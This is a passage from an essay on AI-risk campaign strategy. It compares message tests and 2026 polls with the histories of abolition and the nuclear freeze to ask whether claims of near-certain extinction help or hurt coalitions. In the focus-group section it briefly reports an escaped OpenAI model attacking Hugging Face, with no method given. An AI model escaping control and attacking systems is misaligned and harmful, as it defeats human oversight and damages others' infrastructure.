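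Trippenbach and colleagues' test for the Seismic Foundation and its partners ranked extinction last of six themes. Each participant repeatedly saw four of 18 messages, three per theme, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first on average, and those about children did nearly as well. Extinction did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth. This is a campaign group's test, and its method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them would persuade people who heard it alone.

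The newest test suggests that evidence may matter more than the choice of theme. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservatives and liberals, who registered their reactions moment by moment as they heard a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that the first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script replaced these warnings with the story of a hack that July, in which an escaped OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the hack, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

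Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including an open admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole result. The firm's memo names no client and gives no number of participants, and the script argued for regulation, so the result is best treated like a campaign's own research. Still, it suggests that a warning becomes easier to believe once part of it has come true. Awkwardly for MIRI, participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, such as a "kill switch" for a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A coalition that wants those policies may not need to convince people of doom, though none of the six would ban superintelligence.

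### What people tell pollsters

Public First polled Americans for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, during the debate over the warnings from Anthropic's staff. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% called the risk large or moderate, 15% called it small, and 7% saw none. The 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) matches the first two groups combined. Sputnik's own figure of 78% also includes people who think the risk is small.

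In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue. Even if everyone who thought doom almost certain supported the pause, they would account for only 17 of those 48 points, so at least 64% of the pause's supporters were less pessimistic. A campaign that insisted doom was almost certain would ask most supporters of a pause to accept something they don't believe.

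Other September polls found widespread worry. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, but people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Campaign groups' polls have reported larger majorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until the technology is proven safe. That condition may have made the pause easier to support, as it did in the institute's joint statement. Participants also gave extinction and the replacement of people as top reasons not to develop advanced AI. Seismic's ranking seems to contradict this, but its participants chose the message most likely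 to make them act, which is a different task from rating reasons.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, also from an advocacy group, reports a 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters in which support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question framed it. Campaigners can therefore move a poll result by 19 points by reframing the question, even if no one's opinion changes.

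### The missing comparison

None of these AI studies gave different groups the same warning with only the chance of extinction changed, such as 10%, 50% and 99%. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether a claim of near-certain extinction persuades more or fewer people than a claim of serious risk. The cheap experiment on radical flanks described earlier would answer this too if researchers also asked participants what they thought of the danger and the proposed remedy. Three versions with about 800 people each would require about 2,400 participants, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for any one of their experiments.

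It would be useful to later tell half the participants that one of the speaker's earlier predictions had failed, and see whether the speaker who said 99% loses more trust than the one who said 10%. Researchers should also repeat the test with legislators' staff, since MIRI's case for strong claims is largely about politicians. They should count petition signatures and calls to representatives separately, because a frightening message might increase signatures but reduce calls.

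## Abolition: uncompromising demands and broad alliances

Campaigners who lack experimental evidence tend to look to history. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK cited the abolitionists as activists who changed policy, and two groups that advise animal advocates, Sentience Institute and Animal Charity Evaluators, have studied the British campaign against slavery for lessons. Abolitionists in Britain and the United States argued for decades about how much to demand, and their records show fairly well who joined and who left when the demand changed.

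### The slave trade before slavery

In May 1787 twelve men formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. Nine of them were Quakers, according to Harmer's chronology of the campaign. On 7 June ten of the twelve discussed what to oppose. They thought both the trade that carried people from Africa and slavery itself in the colonies were evil, but most feared that if they attacked both they might end neither. Granville Sharp, whom they elected chairman, wanted to oppose slavery too, but the others overruled him.

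The committee had practical reasons for opposing only the trade. Its campaign did not directly threaten the planters' property. Parliament clearly had the right to regulate commerce, but its authority over the colonies' internal affairs was in doubt. Warships and customs officers could enforce a ban at sea, whereas nobody in London could enforce a law on a Jamaican estate. The committee also expected that planters who could no longer buy replacements would have to treat the people they enslaved better, and that slavery would gradually soften into something like freedom. People who wanted every slave freed could therefore support the same bill as people who were merely horrified by the slave ships.

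The campaign still took twenty years to end the British slave trade. In 1806 the abolitionists' allies in government introduced a bill to stop British traders from supplying foreign territories. UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade* reports that William Wilberforce, the abolitionists' leader in the Commons, and his colleagues played down the bill's wider effects, which opponents noticed only at the third reading. In 1807 Parliament banned the British trade altogether, by a vote of 283 to 16, according to EBSCO.

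About 700,000 people remained enslaved in the British West Indies. Baker (2024), in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*, calls accepting this a deliberate tactic. Conditions did not improve as the committee had forecast, and the abolitionists did not organise again until 1823. Even then, they founded a society for the "mitigation and gradual abolition" of slavery. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led it in the Commons, told MPs he hoped to begin a process that would end slavery, "though not speedily".

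### Elizabeth Heyrick's reply

The following year Elizabeth Heyrick reversed the reasoning of 1787 in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. She wrote that the fear of asking too much had put abolitionists in danger of "losing all by having asked too little".

Heyrick argued in part that moderation had gained nothing. Gradual plans enraged the planters as much as immediate ones did, and the planters accused gradualists of inviting the same massacres. Many opponents of *Pacing the Frontier* treated its mild request in much the same way. Heyrick also thought strong public feeling fades quickly, so a distant deadline gives supporters time to lose interest. And she thought it perverse to reserve freedom for the children of the people who had suffered most. When the planters demanded £64 million in compensation, she answered that the slaves should be compensated first, for years of unpaid labour.

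She did not want to wait for Parliament. She believed that slavery would collapse within months if one person in ten refused to buy slave-grown sugar. Local societies took up the boycott, but slavery continued, and it is unclear whether one in ten people ever joined.

The boycott spread much faster than the demand for immediate abolition, which no organised group adopted until the Sheffield ladies' society did in 1827. The wish for unanimity may help explain the delay. At a public meeting in Leeds in 1826, a minister proposed the boycott, but one speaker objected that it sounded like a threat, and the minister withdrew his motion so that every resolution could pass unanimously. The men's societies worked mainly through such meetings, where a few objectors could keep a strong demand out of the text. Women's societies worked more through private gatherings and visits, and had less need for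 a resolution that a whole town would accept.

People also meant different things by "immediate". A meeting in Bath proposed an "immediate abolition" that would have freed only the women at once, leaving slavery to die out over generations. The Sheffield ladies were willing to accept a temporary state between slavery and freedom. In 1828 some petitioners asked for "speedy abolition", wording that both gradualists and immediatists could sign.

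Two rival petitions in Edinburgh come closer to a test of wording. In October 1830 Andrew Thomson, a clergyman, split a public meeting by demanding immediate abolition. At a second meeting a few days later, his supporters launched their own petition, which attracted 22,000 signatures, while the gradualist one attracted only 1,000. The stronger demand did not reduce the number of signatures, but the wording alone can't explain the 22-to-1 ratio, because Thomson's supporters also benefited from the excitement of a public row and probably worked harder to collect names.

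### What the British settlement cost

The London society had already dropped "mitigation and gradual" from its title that May. In June 1831 it set up the Agency Committee to send lecturers around the country. Each lecturer had to accept that colonial slavery was a crime in the sight of God and that Britain should abolish it immediately and for ever. This creed was as short as a minimal statement but uncompromising, and it did not require lecturers to share an economic theory or a party.

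George Stephen, one of the committee's leaders, later estimated that the number of local societies rose from 200 to 1,200 in a year. He also described the committee as a rebellion of young radicals against timid elders. This account flatters him somewhat, because the elders had been moving in the same direction before the committee existed. The committee broke away in June 1832, but the two societies kept working from the same building, with separate doors.

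Before the general election of December 1832, the campaigners asked candidates to pledge support for immediate abolition. Over 200 candidates who had pledged won seats, according to Baker. Parliamentary reform also helped, by abolishing most of the rotten boroughs, the tiny constituencies where planters had placed their friends. So did a revolt at Christmas 1831, when about 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose against the planters. The rebels did at least as much as the campaign's lecturers to make delay look dangerous. About 540 rebels and 14 white people died. White colonists then destroyed missionaries' chapels, which brought many British churchgoers into the campaign.

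The government then offered a bargain that nobody had pledged to support. It would compensate the owners and require most of the people it freed to keep working for them as "apprentices". In April 1833, 339 delegates from local societies came to London, and many objected to paying slaveholders anything. Buxton reportedly exclaimed that "people's principles are the greatest nuisances in life". Even the Agency Committee's leaders, whose lecturers had spread those principles, spent the next few weeks trying to change the delegates' minds. The episode largely fits Leicht's worry that a movement's members will treat any change of demand as betrayal, although the leaders still got their law.

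Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in August 1833. It gave slave owners £20 million, equal to 40% of the government's spending that year, and gave the enslaved nothing. Children under six went free, but everyone else had to work unpaid for up to six years. Buxton had tried to limit this to one year and lost by seven votes. The National Archives' *1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* quotes the Act's description of the people to be paid, "Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves". The phrase avoids calling anyone an owner, but it still implies a right to those services, which some people thought nobody had ever had.

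Apprenticeship ended in 1838 after another campaign, led largely from outside London. The Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013) observes that, in celebrating victory, abolitionists could forget their quarrels over compensation for slave owners and compulsory work for freed people.

The British evidence favours different approaches at different times. Narrowing the aim in 1787 probably made the 1807 Act possible, since even that took abolitionists twenty years of struggle to win. Gradualism after 1823 achieved very little. A real emancipation law came only a few years after campaigners began demanding immediate abolition, but it passed because its supporters accepted terms that many immediatists considered immoral.

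### The American declaration and the split

*The Agitator*, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, reports that many Americans thought emancipation was a lost cause when the journalist William Lloyd Garrison met the Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lundy in 1828. In December 1833, about sixty delegates met in Philadelphia to found the American Anti-Slavery Society. Garrison drafted their declaration, in which they said that slaves should be freed immediately and that slave owners deserved no compensation.

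The rest of the declaration was more cautious. The delegates conceded that Congress had no power over slavery inside the states, asked it to act only where it did, such as in the capital, and renounced violence. Some members in New York described their aim as immediate emancipation, gradually accomplished, which suggests that the meaning of "immediate" was as flexible in America as in Britain.

By 1838 the society claimed about 1,350 local branches and 250,000 members. It split at its annual meeting in May 1840, although both sides still wanted immediate abolition. A majority voted to put a woman, the antislavery lecturer Abby Kelley, on a committee, and many who had voted against her walked out. Lewis Tappan, a merchant who had paid for much of the society's work, feared that a campaign for women's rights would drive away the churches. He and his allies also disliked Garrison's attacks on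 the clergy and his view that Christians should not vote or hold office under a government that relied on force. Other abolitionists had already founded an antislavery party, which Garrison opposed.

The historian Aileen Kraditor argued in 1969 that Garrison, though easily seen as the purist, had a broader idea of a coalition than Tappan, because he would admit anyone who accepted immediate abolition, whatever else they believed or said. Tappan wanted members whom respectable outsiders could tolerate, because he hoped for broad support beyond the society. A coalition can't always have both a broad membership and broad outside support. *The MisAnthropic Statement* took roughly Garrison's approach, accepting signatories who disagreed on almost everything except Anthropic.

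### More votes for smaller demands

The politicians who took up the cause won votes as they asked for less.

| Election | Party | Votes | Share | Main demand on slavery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Liberty | about 7,000 | 0.3% | End federal support for slavery |
| 1844 | Liberty | about 62,000 | 2% | The same, with equal rights regardless of colour |
| 1848 | Free Soil | about 291,000 | 10% | Keep slavery out of the western territories |
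| 1852 | Free Soil | about 156,000 | 5% | The same, and repeal the Fugitive Slave Act |
| 1856 | Republican | about 1.3 million | 33% | Keep slavery out of the territories |
| 1860 | Republican | about 1.9 million | 40% | The same, while leaving it alone in the states |

The Free Soilers of 1848 dropped the Liberty Party's commitment to racial equality. Some of them opposed slavery in the West mainly because they wanted the land for white farmers. Their candidate, Martin Van Buren, had promised as president to veto any bill to abolish slavery in the capital. In 1852 the party called slavery a sin and demanded the repeal of the Fugitive Slave Act, which made northerners help return people who had escaped. Its vote fell by almost half. In 1860 the Republicans left repeal out of their platform and affirmed each state's right to control its own institutions.

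The wording mattered less than the table suggests. Many of Van Buren's supporters had returned to the Democrats by 1852 for their own reasons. The Republicans grew after Congress opened new territories to slavery in 1854 and the Whigs, one of the two main parties, collapsed. A party with the same platform in 1840 would probably not have won 40% of the vote.

A small party with a strong demand can also help its opponents. In 1844 the Democrat James Polk, who wanted to annex Texas as a slave state, won New York by about 5,100 votes and with it the presidency. The Liberty candidate, James Birney, had about 15,800 votes there. If a third of Birney's voters had chosen the Whig, Henry Clay, and the rest had stayed at home, Clay would have become president:

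5,100 / 15,800 ≈ 32%

Clay was a slaveholder, so the Liberty voters had an honest reason to refuse him. But Polk annexed Texas and fought a war with Mexico, and slaveholders hoped to expand into the land he won. The dispute over slavery in that land then produced the Free Soil Party. The episode can therefore support almost any theory of strategy.

Republicans also distanced themselves from radicals. In October 1859 John Brown led an armed raid on Harpers Ferry, Virginia, to start a slave revolt. A few months later Abraham Lincoln told an audience in New York that "John Brown was no Republican", and the party's platform condemned armed invasions of any state. Northern voters seem to have accepted this distinction, as one would expect from the Austrian experiment on climate groups, but many white southerners refused to see any difference between Lincoln and Brown.

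### The backlash in the slave states

In 1827 Lundy counted 130 antislavery societies in the United States, 106 of them in slave states. They were small and mostly mild, and ten years later the southern ones had practically vanished. Georgia's legislature offered $5,000 for Garrison's arrest and conviction. When the American Anti-Slavery Society posted tracts to prominent southerners in 1835, a crowd in Charleston took them from the post office and burned them. Southern politicians who had once called slavery a necessary evil increasingly called it a positive good.

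Virginia's legislators debated gradual emancipation in January 1832 and voted 73 to 58 against taking action, nearly two years before the society existed. This timing weakens critics' plausible argument that the immediatists silenced southern moderates. The legislators were responding to Nat Turner's slave revolt of August 1831, which many southerners blamed on Garrison without good evidence. Cotton had also made slavery much more profitable, so southern legislators had strong reasons to defend it regardless of what abolitionists wrote.

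The backlash also won the abolitionists support in the North. From 1836 to 1844, the House of Representatives set aside all petitions about slavery without discussing them. Northerners who cared little about slavery still valued the right to petition, and some began to think that slaveholders threatened the liberty of white northerners too. The abolitionists gained allies who did not share their central belief without softening their demands.

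By 1860 the South would not accept even the narrowest antislavery demand. Lincoln had promised to leave slavery alone in the states, but seven of them seceded before he took office. Slaveholders then went to war over a limited demand, which fits Heyrick's earlier claim that they would fight a small demand as hard as a large one.

### Did Garrison's immediatists help?

The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes abolitionism as the radical wing of the antislavery movement. Historians have long disputed what that wing achieved. *The Sin of Slavery*, a short biography, says that William Lloyd Garrison did more than anyone else to make slavery an urgent public issue. His colleague Wendell Phillips said there was almost no antislavery excitement before Garrison, according to The New York Review of Books. In 1933, Gilbert Barnes argued that Garrison was a liability and gave most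 of the credit to evangelical organisers such as Theodore Weld.

Garrison's defenders can point to the society's growth in the 1830s and to its petitions to Congress, which carried about 400,000 signatures in 1837 and 1838, though many people signed more than one. His critics can point to the mob that dragged him through the streets of Boston in 1835 and the one that killed the editor Elijah Lovejoy in Illinois in 1837. FSCJ's *William Lloyd Garrison*, a college textbook chapter, describes abolitionists as a small group whom most white Americans detested. Garrison's newspaper never had more than a few thousand subscribers. In 1854, as other opponents of slavery were founding the Republican Party, he burned a copy of the Constitution in public.

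Both sides are partly right, because the immediatists could be both hated and influential. They persuaded few Americans to join them, but they put slavery on the agenda and provoked slaveholders into measures that alarmed the North. Such influence is hard to plan, since it depends on opponents overreacting. It also did not lead to a peaceful settlement. In *The Abolitionist Imagination*, a collection of essays, McClay argues that the abolitionists' zealotry helped cause a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and that they would not consider the harm reform might do. Stauffer replies in the same book that they were less fragmented and out of touch than critics think, and agreed on emancipation and racial equality. He may be right about their unity, but that doesn't answer McClay's point about the war. A better answer is that about four million people were enslaved in 1860, and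 the harm of leaving them enslaved has to be considered too.

Emancipation came through the Republican Party, which had promised not to attempt it. Lincoln declared the slaves in rebel territory free in 1863 as a war measure, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. Abolitionists who had supported the war gained a powerful ally, but The Civil War Monitor's *Abolitionists at War* argues that they came to share the politicians' more limited goals and lost sight of civil equality. Garrison wanted to close the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1865, but Phillips thought its work was unfinished and kept it open for another five years.

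### Moral certainty and forecasts

Abolitionists were certain about a wrong that already existed. A man who had escaped from a plantation could describe it to an audience, and sceptics could go and look. Heyrick held that the slave had a right to freedom whatever happened to the planters, so no prediction about the sugar trade could refute her. The claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone is a forecast of something no one has witnessed, and it could be false. We can therefore learn something from the history of abolition about demanding a ban, but very little about putting the risk at 99% instead of 20%.

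The abolitionists also made forecasts, with mixed results. The 1787 committee was wrong to expect that slavery would soften by itself. Heyrick was too hopeful about the boycott but right that emancipation would not lead to a massacre. She relied on Clarkson, who had studied more than 500,000 freed people and reported no case of revenge. The most confident predictions of disaster came from the slaveholders, who said that freed people would kill all the whites. They had predicted trouble even when Parliament proposed to let more air into the holds of slave ships. This precedent is only weak support for doubting AI doom, because slaveholders made money if people believed their predictions.

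### Learning from a movement that won

People study abolition because it succeeded, which may make its methods look better than they are. Suppose that 200 movements make uncompromising demands and 10 of them win, while 40 movements make moderate demands and 4 win. Of the 14 winners, 10 were uncompromising, so someone who studied only the winners would conclude that refusing to compromise works better. But the uncompromising movements won 5% of the time and the moderate ones 10%. To learn which approach works better, researchers also need to study failed movements, which few books cover.

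*In Search of Abolitionist Modernity* (2021) recounts how two veterans of the American antislavery movement quarrelled in print in the 1880s over who had started the campaign. One of them credited Charles Osborn, an obscure Quaker who, he said, had arrived at the doctrine of immediate abolition in 1814. If so, the demand achieved almost nothing for about fifteen years, and something other than its boldness must explain why it spread in the 1830s.

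Gradualists also had successes that have been forgotten. Pennsylvania in 1780 and New York in 1799 passed laws that freed only children born afterwards, and only once they had grown up. These laws were slow, and unjust to the people they left enslaved, but they put both states on the way to ending slavery without a war. Slaveholders were far weaker there than in Georgia, so the same laws might never have passed further south. According to U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014), historians have often portrayed supporters of gradual emancipation as less ardent than the immediatists, a portrayal that hindsight makes easier.

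## The nuclear freeze: one demand for people with different fears

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s is a useful contrast to abolition because it never got a freeze, although about three in four Americans supported one. It also resembles the campaign on AI risk more closely than abolition does, because its members feared a disaster that had never happened, disagreed about how likely it was, and wanted two rival powers to stop building nuclear weapons at the same time.

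### What Randall Forsberg asked for

Randall Forsberg entered arms control as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on banning nuclear tests had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Russians would accept only three. She wondered why they hadn't compromised on five, according to a book excerpt from Macmillan.

By 1979 she was studying for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and giving talks to peace groups. Several of these groups already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. In December she told a national meeting of activists that if they asked both superpowers to stop, the great majority of Americans would agree, according to Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She had earlier wanted to pair the freeze with a demand for non-intervention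 abroad, but dropped it. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral".

Three religious peace groups and Forsberg's institute published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. She asked the United States and the Soviet Union for a mutual freeze, under which both would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and any new planes whose main purpose was to carry them. She presented this as a first step that each side could verify, with reductions to follow.

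Forsberg later filled in some details. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* reports that her version would also have stopped the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, while letting both countries maintain the weapons they had. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, she argued that the freeze had to be complete so that it would be easier to verify. This is plausible, since any new missile would be a violation and inspectors wouldn't need to count them. But experts disagreed about what satellites could detect. The Texas Observer (1982) quoted an arms control specialist who doubted that anyone could verify a halt to warhead production.

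### Why so many groups could support it

Pacifists could back the freeze as a first step towards disarmament. Arms controllers, who mostly accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union would keep nuclear weapons, could back it because it would preserve the rough balance between them and block new missiles that might tempt one side to strike first. Churches could treat it as a moral appeal without deciding whether nuclear deterrence was ever justified. Town councils had no power over nuclear policy, so they could pass a resolution as a complaint to Washington without having to carry out the freeze themselves. Kemper's *More Than a FREEZE* adds business people who worried about the federal deficit or about losing trade with the Soviet Union.

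None of them had to say how likely a nuclear war was. They did have to accept that both sides should stop, and this condition brought in far more people than it put off. Kemper cites polls in which over 80% of Americans wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons, and 82% opposed disarming alone. If the same people answered both questions, at least

80% + 82% − 100% = 62%

held both opinions. The peace groups' original demand, an American halt without a Soviet one, would have lost many of them. Most Americans also thought the Soviet Union was hostile and untrustworthy, which made the word "verifiable" nearly as important as "mutual".

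Some supporters doubted that the freeze would work. Veterans of earlier arms talks warned that it would take years to negotiate and would distract from SALT II, a treaty the two countries had already signed. According to the National Academies, some of these doubters endorsed the freeze anyway to push President Ronald Reagan back into negotiations. They were much like the signatories of the 2023 pause letter who wanted attention to the issue more than a pause.

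Nobody ever produced an authoritative text setting out all the terms of the freeze. Fighter aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs were a particular problem, and Forsberg had several possible solutions. Negotiators in Geneva would have had to choose one, though voters in Vermont did not. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the whole proposal "a false answer" to a real problem.

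### What the activists argued about

Activists who supported the same demand still quarrelled about much else. The sociologist Robert Benford did fieldwork in the disarmament movement in Austin, Texas, and identified 51 frame disputes, which he divided into three types in a 1993 article.

Activists in a dispute over the diagnosis disagree about what is wrong or who is to blame. According to *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), peace groups variously blamed moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, the United States, the Soviet Union, or both countries. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter, describes how this divided the Austin groups. Some wanted to talk about underlying causes, such as the power of weapons manufacturers, and others about the politicians and policies of the day.

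Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* describes a dispute over the remedy within the national movement. Many newcomers wanted a moderate electoral campaign for the freeze alone. Older and more radical peace groups saw the arms race as a symptom, and objected that a freeze would leave the other causes of war in place.

Benford called the third type a frame resonance dispute, in which activists disagree about how to present the problem so that the most people will join in. In an example from California, which was not among his 51 cases, the organisers of a ballot measure first asked for a freeze and for the government to spend the savings on human needs. When polls suggested that the measure would lose, they cut the spending demand, and the measure passed in November 1982. Kemper credits much of the narrowing to Harold Willens, a millionaire who brought the campaign money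 and respectability but annoyed its grassroots members.

People who argue about near-certain doom often mix up the first and third types of disagreement. Shlegeris and Yudkowsky disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is. John Sherman's greatest fear is extinction, but he prefers to approach people through their worries about children and data centres. He disagrees with MIRI mainly about presentation. Message tests could help settle that disagreement, but not the one between Shlegeris and Yudkowsky.

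Benford concluded that frame disputes both harmed and helped the movement. They shaped how it was organised, how its groups got on, and how members saw themselves. According to Kretschmer's account of his findings, groups at the radical and moderate extremes suffered the worst factionalism and eventually fell apart. She also thinks splits can leave a movement with more ways to take part, since someone unwilling to pour blood on a missile may be willing to write to a senator. Benford studied one city, so his count is weak evidence of how often other movements argue, but his study suggests that a shared demand can hold a coalition together without resolving its disputes.

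### Doom and the belief that action works

In a separate study, Benford identified four "vocabularies of motive", the kinds of reasons activists gave themselves and others for taking part. The reasons were that the danger was terrible (severity), that people had to act soon (urgency), that action could succeed (efficacy), and that people had a duty to act (propriety).

These reasons can undermine each other. Benford and Snow report that activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the nuclear threat weakened their own sense that they could do anything about it. They responded by emphasizing duty, which requires people to act even when success is unlikely. An appeal to duty may keep committed activists going, but it seems less likely to attract new people.

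Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, drew thousands of people into the movement with a speech about what a nuclear bomb would do to the town where she was speaking. Insiders called these speeches "bombing runs". By 1984 the director of Caldicott's former organisation, Physicians for Social Responsibility, thought their time had passed. *Scared stiff* (1986), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that she said she knew this when somebody interrupted a speech to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

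The same article attributes the freeze campaign's growth in 1982 to the credible hope it offered. By 1985 many supporters had lost hope in a freeze, and some became inactive again. The article also cites a 1983 study by the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw, who found that antinuclear activists thought nuclear war more likely than the general public did, but also more preventable. People can therefore think nuclear war likely and still campaign against it. The study can't show whether believing war was preventable led people to activism, because they may have come to believe that protest works after they started protesting.

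People may also change their minds after signing something. Freeze petitioners noticed that passers-by were more likely to read a leaflet after signing than before, perhaps because they then wanted reasons for having signed. If this observation, which was not an experiment, is right, a mild joint statement could lead some signatories to learn about the issue and accept stronger claims, as well as count existing supporters.

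### Treating a possible extinction as certain

Campaigners could support a freeze without believing that nuclear war would cause extinction, since the risk of a war that killed a hundred million people would be reason enough. Some writers and scientists did raise the possibility of extinction. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which first appeared in The New Yorker, the journalist Jonathan Schell reviewed effects such as damage to the ozone layer and concluded that nobody understood the earth well enough to know whether a nuclear war would end the human species. He thought it would be as wrong to rule extinction out as to call it certain.

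Schell then considered how people should act without knowing whether nuclear war would cause extinction. Unlike most disasters, extinction would leave no survivors to learn from the mistake, and it would prevent all future generations from existing, so he thought we had no right to gamble with it. He accepted that a possibility and a certainty are very different scientifically, but wrote that "morally they are the same". He concluded that we must treat nuclear weapons as if we knew that using them would end our species.

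This argument would suit a divided coalition, because someone who puts the risk at 5% could accept it as readily as someone who puts it at 95%. Taken literally, though, it gives us no way to compare policies. Suppose keeping a reduced nuclear arsenal carries a 2% chance of extinction, while abolishing nuclear weapons still carries a 1% chance because countries might secretly rebuild them during a war. If we must treat every possible extinction as certain, both policies count as equally disastrous, even though one is twice as dangerous. Gowers's calculation of expected lives saved avoids this problem. The objection doesn't affect Schell's weaker point that even a small chance of extinction justifies a great effort, which may be all a coalition needs.

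Schell supported a freeze as a first step, but he thought that people would eventually have to reinvent politics, because sovereign states that settle disputes by war would always be tempted to build the bomb. MIRI argues that people will accept a large remedy only if they understand how large the danger is, but Schell's example shows that a person can describe a very large danger and still join a campaign for a modest remedy.

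### The dispute over nuclear winter

In December 1983 the journal Science published two papers on what smoke from a nuclear war would do to the climate. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that soot from burning cities could block most sunlight and cool land to between −15°C and −25°C. In the second, biologists led by Paul Ehrlich wrote that human extinction "cannot be excluded".

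The biologists' wording is about as cautious as Schell's. The physicists' temperature estimates were bolder, because their simple model left out winds and the warming influence of the oceans. Sagan had described the results in Parade, a popular Sunday magazine, almost two months before the papers came out.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider found much milder cooling using a three-dimensional model. They wrote that the chance of the original apocalyptic outcome had fallen to a "vanishingly low level", although they still thought the cooling could ruin harvests. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might damage farming across South Asia, but it did not. Burning oil wells are a poor guide to the effects of burning cities, but the failed forecast gave critics an easy reason to distrust him. Since 2007, studies using newer climate models have again projected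 severe cooling after a large nuclear war, with famine as the main cause of death.

The claim that extinction could not be excluded has held up better than the specific temperatures predicted for a nuclear winter. But people who accepted the science could still disagree about what to do. In 1985 the Pentagon acknowledged that nuclear winter was possible and argued that this made deterrence and missile defence more important.

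Fear of nuclear winter also came too late to explain the growth of the freeze campaign. Sagan's article appeared on 30 October 1983, one day before the Senate rejected the freeze.

### From town meetings to the Senate

The campaign began with local votes. In November 1980, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts passed the first freeze referendum. By the end of 1982, according to figures Kemper cites, 446 New England town meetings, 275 city governments and 12 state legislatures had passed freeze resolutions. On 12 June 1982, a crowd usually estimated at 750,000 to a million people marched to Central Park in New York. That November, some form of the freeze was on 28 state or local ballots and passed on 25.

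The wording became weaker once politicians adopted the cause. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution asking the two superpowers to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. Forsberg and other movement leaders were disappointed because they wanted an immediate freeze. Reagan backed a rival resolution that put reductions to equal levels before a freeze instead of after it. In August the House of Representatives chose that resolution over the freeze by 204 votes to 202.

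The House finally passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. Opponents had loaded it with amendments by then, including one that would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Both sides claimed victory. The resolution was not binding, and later that month the House voted by 239 to 186 to release $625 million for the MX, a new long-range missile that the freeze was meant to stop. The House has 435 members, so at least

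278 + 239 − 435 = 82

of them voted for both the freeze and the missile.

In October the Senate set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment by 58 votes to 40. Senators who had voted against it could then support a milder plan called the build-down, under which each side would retire two old warheads for every new one. The Senate voted 84 to 13 to keep that plan under consideration, on the condition that its sponsors immediately withdraw it.

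The campaigners had learned that members of Congress could back a freeze resolution and still vote for the MX missile. In December 1983 they decided to ask Congress to cut off money for testing and deploying new weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. Members could no longer do both, and the number of supporters in Congress fell. That fall somewhat overstates how much support the coalition lost, because many of the members who left had never been willing to stop a missile.

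### Reagan's change of tone

Early in Reagan's presidency, his officials said the United States should be able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. In the spring of 1982, as the freeze campaign spread, Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Talks on reducing long-range weapons opened that June. He remained hostile to the campaign, and later that year he said foreign agents had helped instigate it. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had made this charge easier to make by endorsing a freeze in May.

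Reagan won re-election easily in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. By then the freeze campaign had become closely tied to the Democrats and had used up most of its money and volunteers. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their countries' land-based medium-range missiles.

### Did politicians absorb the movement or give in to it?

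The sociologist David Meyer, who has studied the freeze for decades, thinks its simple demand helped it both grow and decline. In *How to Save the World*, he observes that movements grow around demands that fit on a placard and falter when they have to specify the details. They also decline when governments seem to be dealing with the problem. Once Reagan was talking about peace and his negotiators were meeting the Russians, many supporters saw less need to march, although military spending kept rising and new American missiles arrived in Europe. Kemper quotes Meyer's earlier judgement that Congress debated the freeze in "a stripped-down version without the meaning the early supporters intended".

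Meyer sees the same pattern in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The treaty followed a large protest movement, but the number of tests then rose because both countries moved them underground. A coalition that asks for a global slowdown in AI could similarly get talks and a new agency while companies continue much as before.

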